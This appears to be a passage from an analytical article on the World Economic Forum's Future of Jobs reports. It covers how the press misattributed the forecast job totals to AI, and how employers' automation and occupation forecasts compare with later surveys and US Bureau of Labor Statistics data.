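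The occupations projected to add the most jobs are mostly outside computing. After farm work, the largest projected gains are 10 million jobs in construction trades and 8 million in nursing. Cashier jobs are projected to fall by 11 million, and jobs for stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants by 5 million each. Some digital occupations are also projected to shrink, with web developers down 22% and software testers down 16%.

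### How the press reports the number

Some news stories nevertheless wrongly credited AI with the whole gain. In trend.at's *WEF* (2026), the Austrian news agency APA opened by saying that upheaval caused by AI would produce a net 89 million new jobs, more than 200 times the Forum's estimate of AI's net effect. APA attributed the totals to employers' expectations only later in the story. A German finance site ran the same opening under the headline *Umwälzungen durch KI* (2026), or "Upheavals caused by AI".

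Euronews' *World Economic Forum projects 89 million more jobs by 2032* (2026) did better, because its summary attributes the figure to large employers and describes AI's net effect as close to zero. Euronews' French article, *WEF : les employeurs prévoient 89 millions d'emplois nets supplémentaires d'ici 2032* (2026), names employers in the headline. CNN's 2023 headline said that 14 million jobs "will vanish", although Horowitz made clear in the article that this was what employers expected.

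The Forum's own publicity also expressed this certainty. Its first press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), said that technological and other changes would lead to a net loss of over five million jobs. Its 2018 headline promised that a "Robot Revolution Will Still Create 58 Million Net New Jobs", though the text below used "could" and "may". The January 2025 press release for the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) said the report "reveals that job disruption will equate to 22% of jobs by 2030". *AI is speeding workforce turnover* (Ni, 2026), an article on the Forum's website, stated that 170 million jobs "will be created" by 2030, directly after a passage about AI transforming work. A reader could easily attribute all 170 million jobs to AI, although the Forum had attributed 11 million to it.

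The Forum was more careful in December 2026, when its web page for the new edition opened with "Employers expect 89 million more jobs by 2032". Even that wording is slightly inaccurate, because the Forum calculated the 89 million itself.

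## Whether past forecasts came true

The forecasts in the 2016, 2018 and 2020 editions have reached their end dates, while those in later editions are still running. There is no good way to score the job totals in the expired forecasts, but employers' predictions about automation and some occupations are easier to check. Employers expected machines to take over work much faster than later surveys suggest they did. The occupation forecasts have a mixed record.

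### Why the job totals are hard to score

The Forum's totals cover jobs that macrotrends create or displace. Checking the 2020 edition's figure of 85 million displaced jobs would require knowing how many jobs there would have been in 2025 without those trends. Statistical offices count the people in an occupation but don't record why the number changed. If a company cuts 20 clerks because of new software and 30 because it lost a big customer, the official count falls by 50.

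Some countries publish figures for gross job gains and losses, but these count changes at individual workplaces, so they measure something different from the Forum's figures. In the US, private workplaces that open or expand add 7 to 8 million jobs in a typical quarter, and those that close or shrink remove nearly as many. If a bank closes one branch and opens another with the same number of tellers, these statistics show both a loss and a gain, while the Forum's method would show no change.

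Growth in total employment doesn't show whether the Forum was right to predict job gains in 2018 and 2020. The ILO estimates that about 3.3 billion people had work in 2019. The number fell by more than 100 million in 2020, passed its 2019 level by 2022 and reached about 3.6 billion in 2025. That rise is far larger than the 12 million jobs the Forum predicted for 2020 to 2025, but the world's working-age population was growing throughout, so total employment could have grown by 300 million even if the macrotrends had removed 12 million jobs instead of adding 12 million. The ILO's totals also include small farmers and self-employed people, whom the Forum's 2018 calculation excluded.

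The ILO's figures aren't precise enough to detect such small differences. An error of 1% in 3.3 billion jobs is 33 million, more than the entire net change in jobs projected in the 2016 or 2020 edition. The Forum never predicted a collapse in world employment by 2025, and the ILO's figures rule one out.

The pandemic came at the end of the 2016 edition's forecast period, in the middle of the 2018 edition's and at the start of the 2020 edition's. Employers surveyed in 2015 or early 2018 couldn't have foreseen it. The pandemic also makes the 2016 forecast look better than it was, because the forecast was for a net loss of jobs and its period ended in a year when employment fell sharply for an unrelated reason.

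### Machines' share of the work

Task shares allow a clearer test, because each survey records the current split as well as a forecast. An earlier forecast can therefore be checked against the current split in a later survey.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time of the survey | Employers' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, more than half by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
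| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly machines, 30% people and machines together | About a third each for people, machines and both together by 2030 |

The 2018 forecast was that machines' share would rise by 13 percentage points by 2022. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), which used a survey from around the end of that period, put the share only 5 points above its 2018 level. In 2020, employers expected the share to rise by 14 points in five years. At a steady pace, it would have reached about 40% by the 2023 survey, but it had risen by only one point since 2020.

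A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the employers' forecast both times. For 2022, it would have been 5 points too low, while the employers' was 8 points too high. Starting from 2020, it would have been 1 point too low, while the employers' path was about 6 points too high.

The World Economic Forum acknowledged the shortfall and noted that the 2020 edition had appeared during lockdowns and remote working, "when expectations for increasing automation were high". That may explain some of the optimism in 2020, but not why employers in 2018 already expected machines to do more than half of the work by 2025.

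The Forum described its new forecast, that machines would do 42% of business tasks by 2027, as 5% lower than its old forecast of 47% by 2025. The difference is 5 percentage points, and the real revision is larger because the new forecast allows two more years. A steady rise from 34% in 2023 to 42% in 2027 would reach about 38% in 2025, 9 points below the old forecast. Even the new forecast required the share to rise by about 2 points a year, after it had risen by only 1 point in the previous two and a half years.

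The Forum also took the small increase as a sign of "augmentation rather than automation", meaning that machines had helped workers instead of replacing them. But the survey divided all tasks between people and machines, with no category for work they did together. Firms that had given their staff better software would therefore have answered much the same as firms that had changed nothing.

The 2025 edition added the missing category for tasks that people and machines do together. This is an improvement, because a lot of work with software is shared, but it also meant the figures were not directly comparable with earlier editions just when the 2018 and 2020 forecasts for 2025 could be checked. Machines' share did not necessarily fall from 34% to 22%, because firms probably moved some tasks they used to credit to machines into the new category.

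Machines did 22% of tasks mainly on their own, and people and machines did another 30% jointly. For machines' share to reach the 47% forecast in 2020, 25 of those 30 percentage points, or about five sixths of the joint work, would have to count as machine work. If half of it counts, machines' share is 37%, which is 10 points below the forecast. The forecast was probably too high, but the new categories leave the size of the error uncertain.

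These outcomes are also opinions, since few companies measure how many hours of each task a machine performs. Different companies answered each survey, so a 1-point change could easily come from the mix of firms. A shortfall of 8 points is harder to dismiss, though a change in the sample could account for part of it.

The Forum tied its 2018 and 2020 job totals to a shift of work from people to machines, which was slow up to 2023. If the shift was less than half as large as employers expected, it probably displaced and created fewer jobs than the Forum projected. If the 2018 totals shrank in proportion, to 5/13 of their published size, jobs created would fall from 133 million to 51 million, jobs displaced from 75 million to 29 million, and the net gain from 58 million to 22 million. This is only a rough illustration, because jobs needn't change in proportion to tasks, but it suggests that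 both 2018 totals were too high.

Automation may not stay this slow. AI has improved a lot since the 2023 survey, and Gibson reports that in the 2027 edition employers expect to use it in 79% of roles. That figure doesn't continue the old series either, because using AI in a role could mean anything from drafting the occasional email to doing most of the job.

### Occupations that the Forum expected to shrink

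In its 2018 edition, the World Economic Forum listed bank tellers, cashiers, data entry clerks, secretaries and auditors among the jobs that would become increasingly redundant by 2022. The 2020 edition again listed accountants and auditors, this time for 2025. Official US figures allow a partial check, but they cover only one country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns against close comparisons between years of its employer survey, so only fairly large changes are informative.

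The Forum was right that the number of bank tellers and cashiers would fall in the US. Between 2018 and 2022, the number of tellers fell by roughly a quarter, from about 470,000 to about 350,000, and cashiers fell from about 3.6 million to 3.3 million. These were fairly easy predictions, since the Forum itself described them as a continuation of existing trends, with cash machines replacing tellers and self-checkouts replacing cashiers.

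The World Economic Forum's 2018 and 2020 editions forecast a decline in accountants and auditors, but in the US their number rose from about 1.26 million in 2018 to 1.4 million in 2022 and about 1.45 million in 2024. The 2025 edition again placed them among the fastest-declining jobs, this time up to 2030. That forecast may well prove right because of AI, but the earlier two would still have been wrong.

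The 2016 forecast of a net job loss depended on a decline in office and administrative work. The US, the largest of the 15 economies and regions covered, had about 21.8 million of these jobs in May 2015 and about the same number three years into the forecast, in May 2018. Later figures aren't a fair comparison, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics moved stock clerks to a different occupational group and the pandemic then disrupted employment. Office employment may have fallen in the other economies.

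The Forum did better on some growing occupations. It listed data analysts and scientists among the roles in growing demand in both 2018 and 2020. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, compared the Bureau's projections with later employment and found that the number of US data scientists had grown by 553%, rather than the projected 23%. Some of that increase may come from relabelling, because data scientists only got their own category in the 2018 edition of the official US classification. Even so, employers seem to have noticed the demand before the government's forecasters did.

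All of these tests check only whether jobs grew or declined, not by how much. The global lists in the 2018 and 2020 editions named growing and declining jobs but gave no numbers for each, so a forecast of decline would count as correct whether an occupation lost 2% of its workers or 40%. The newer editions give numbers for individual occupations, so forecasts such as the loss of 11 million cashier jobs by 2032 will be easier to check.

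### The 57% figure for skills

The Forum also asks employers what share of workers' core skills will change over the next few years. In the 2025 edition, it put this "skill instability" at 39%, down from 44% in 2023 and a high of 57% in 2020, after the pandemic began. The Forum suggested that training might explain the decline, since half of workers had now completed some, up from 41% in the 2023 edition.

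The 57% doesn't match the summary of the Forum's 2020 report, which projected that 40% of core skills would change for workers who stayed in their roles. The higher number may cover more workers, or the Forum may have recalculated it later, but the 2025 summary doesn't explain the difference.

With the figure originally published for 2020, the series is 42% in 2018, 40% in 2020, 44% in 2023, 39% in 2025 and 40% in the 2027 edition. It does not peak in 2020, so there is no large decline for training to explain.

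It's also a little suspicious that employers always expect about 40% of skills to change. They gave nearly the same estimate before the pandemic, during it and after generative AI had spread through offices. Skills may really change at a steady rate, or "about two fifths" may simply be what people say when asked to put a number on something they have never measured. We can't tell which from the surveys, because employers forecast how much skills will change but don't report how much they have changed since the last forecast. Official statistics have no equivalent measure.

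### Who checks the forecasts

The Forum evaluated its forecasts most clearly in a short passage on task shares in the 2023 edition, where it compared employers' earlier expectations with a new measurement and admitted that automation had been slower than employers had expected. Horowitz's CNN story used the same survey figures, so it wasn't an independent check.

More often, the Forum compares one forecast with another. In the 2020 edition, it wrote that a central finding from 2018 "continues to hold": people and machines would spend equal amounts of time on current tasks by 2025. But 2025 was still five years away, so this meant only that employers' expectations had not changed. Similarly, in the key findings for the 2027 edition, the Forum compares the 40% of skills that employers now expect to change with the 39% they expected two years earlier.

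According to the World Economic Forum, the 2018 edition also used LinkedIn data to show which roles had recently been emerging and declining in several industries and regions. These data can show whether a new forecast continues an existing trend, but they do not test past forecasts. An evaluation would have to start from what the Forum predicted in 2016. The 2020 edition used five years of LinkedIn data to study how people moved into growing occupations.

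The US Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its projections much more systematically. It projects American employment about ten years ahead. Rosenthal (1997), then head of its projections office, explained that the bureau evaluates each projection when its target year arrives, partly to find weaknesses in its methods. The bureau published separate evaluations of its 1995 projections for the labour force, industries and occupations.

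The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest evaluations compare its projections for 2014 to 2024 with what happened. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the bureau correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time. But US employment grew strongly over the decade, so someone who predicted growth for every group would also have been right quite often.

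The Bureau of Labor Statistics was much further off on total employment. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that the Bureau had projected job growth of 0.6% a year and that the actual rate was 1.3%. Over ten years, those rates amount to growth of about 6% and about 14%. The Bureau also got the direction of change in manufacturing employment wrong.

The Bureau doesn't judge its forecasts by direction alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also calculates a dissimilarity index, which shows how far the projected mix of jobs was from the actual one. In its usual form, the formula is

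dissimilarity index = ½ × sum over all occupations of |projected share − actual share|

Suppose a forecaster expects half of all workers to be in offices and half in care, and the actual split is 45% and 55%. Each share is wrong by 5 points, so the index is ½ × (5 + 5), or 5 points, which means 5% of workers would have to change occupation to make the forecast correct.

The Bureau then compares its projections with a "naïve" forecast, in which every occupation keeps its current share of total employment, to test whether its more elaborate model is more accurate. Employers' task share forecasts would have failed a similar test in both 2022 and 2023.

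Heppner's evaluation suggests that the Bureau tends to underestimate change and the Forum's employers tend to overestimate it. The Bureau often gets the direction of change right, but Heppner found that the overall mix of jobs had historically changed two to three times as much as it projected. Employers expected machines' share of tasks to rise 13 percentage points by 2022, but the later survey showed a rise of 5. The employers' overestimate fits the central bank surveys, in which executives' forecasts exaggerated the differences between firms.

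The Bureau's record is therefore not obviously better than the Forum's, and the two forecast different quantities. The Bureau's main advantage is that it forecasts total employment in each occupation, whatever the cause of any change, and later counts it, so anyone can see how wrong the forecast was. There is no such count to compare with the Forum's job totals at the end of the forecast period.

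### The 65% claim

In the 2016 edition, the World Economic Forum wrote that "by one popular estimate" 65% of children then entering primary school would end up in completely new types of job. This is one of the edition's best-known predictions, but it didn't come from the survey. Politicians and education companies have since repeated the figure, often as the Forum's own finding.

In 2017, the BBC radio programme *More or Less* tried to find the source of the number. The programme traced it to a 2011 book by the American academic Cathy Davidson, who had since stopped using the number, and from there to an Australian source that no longer seemed to exist. There was apparently no study behind the number that anyone could examine.

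The children in question are now about 16, so it is too early to say what jobs they will have. Even in 2050, the answer would depend on what counts as a new type of job. For example, a driver who gets deliveries through an app could be counted in a new occupation, because app-based delivery work barely existed in 2006, or in an old one, because people made deliveries for a living before there were cars.
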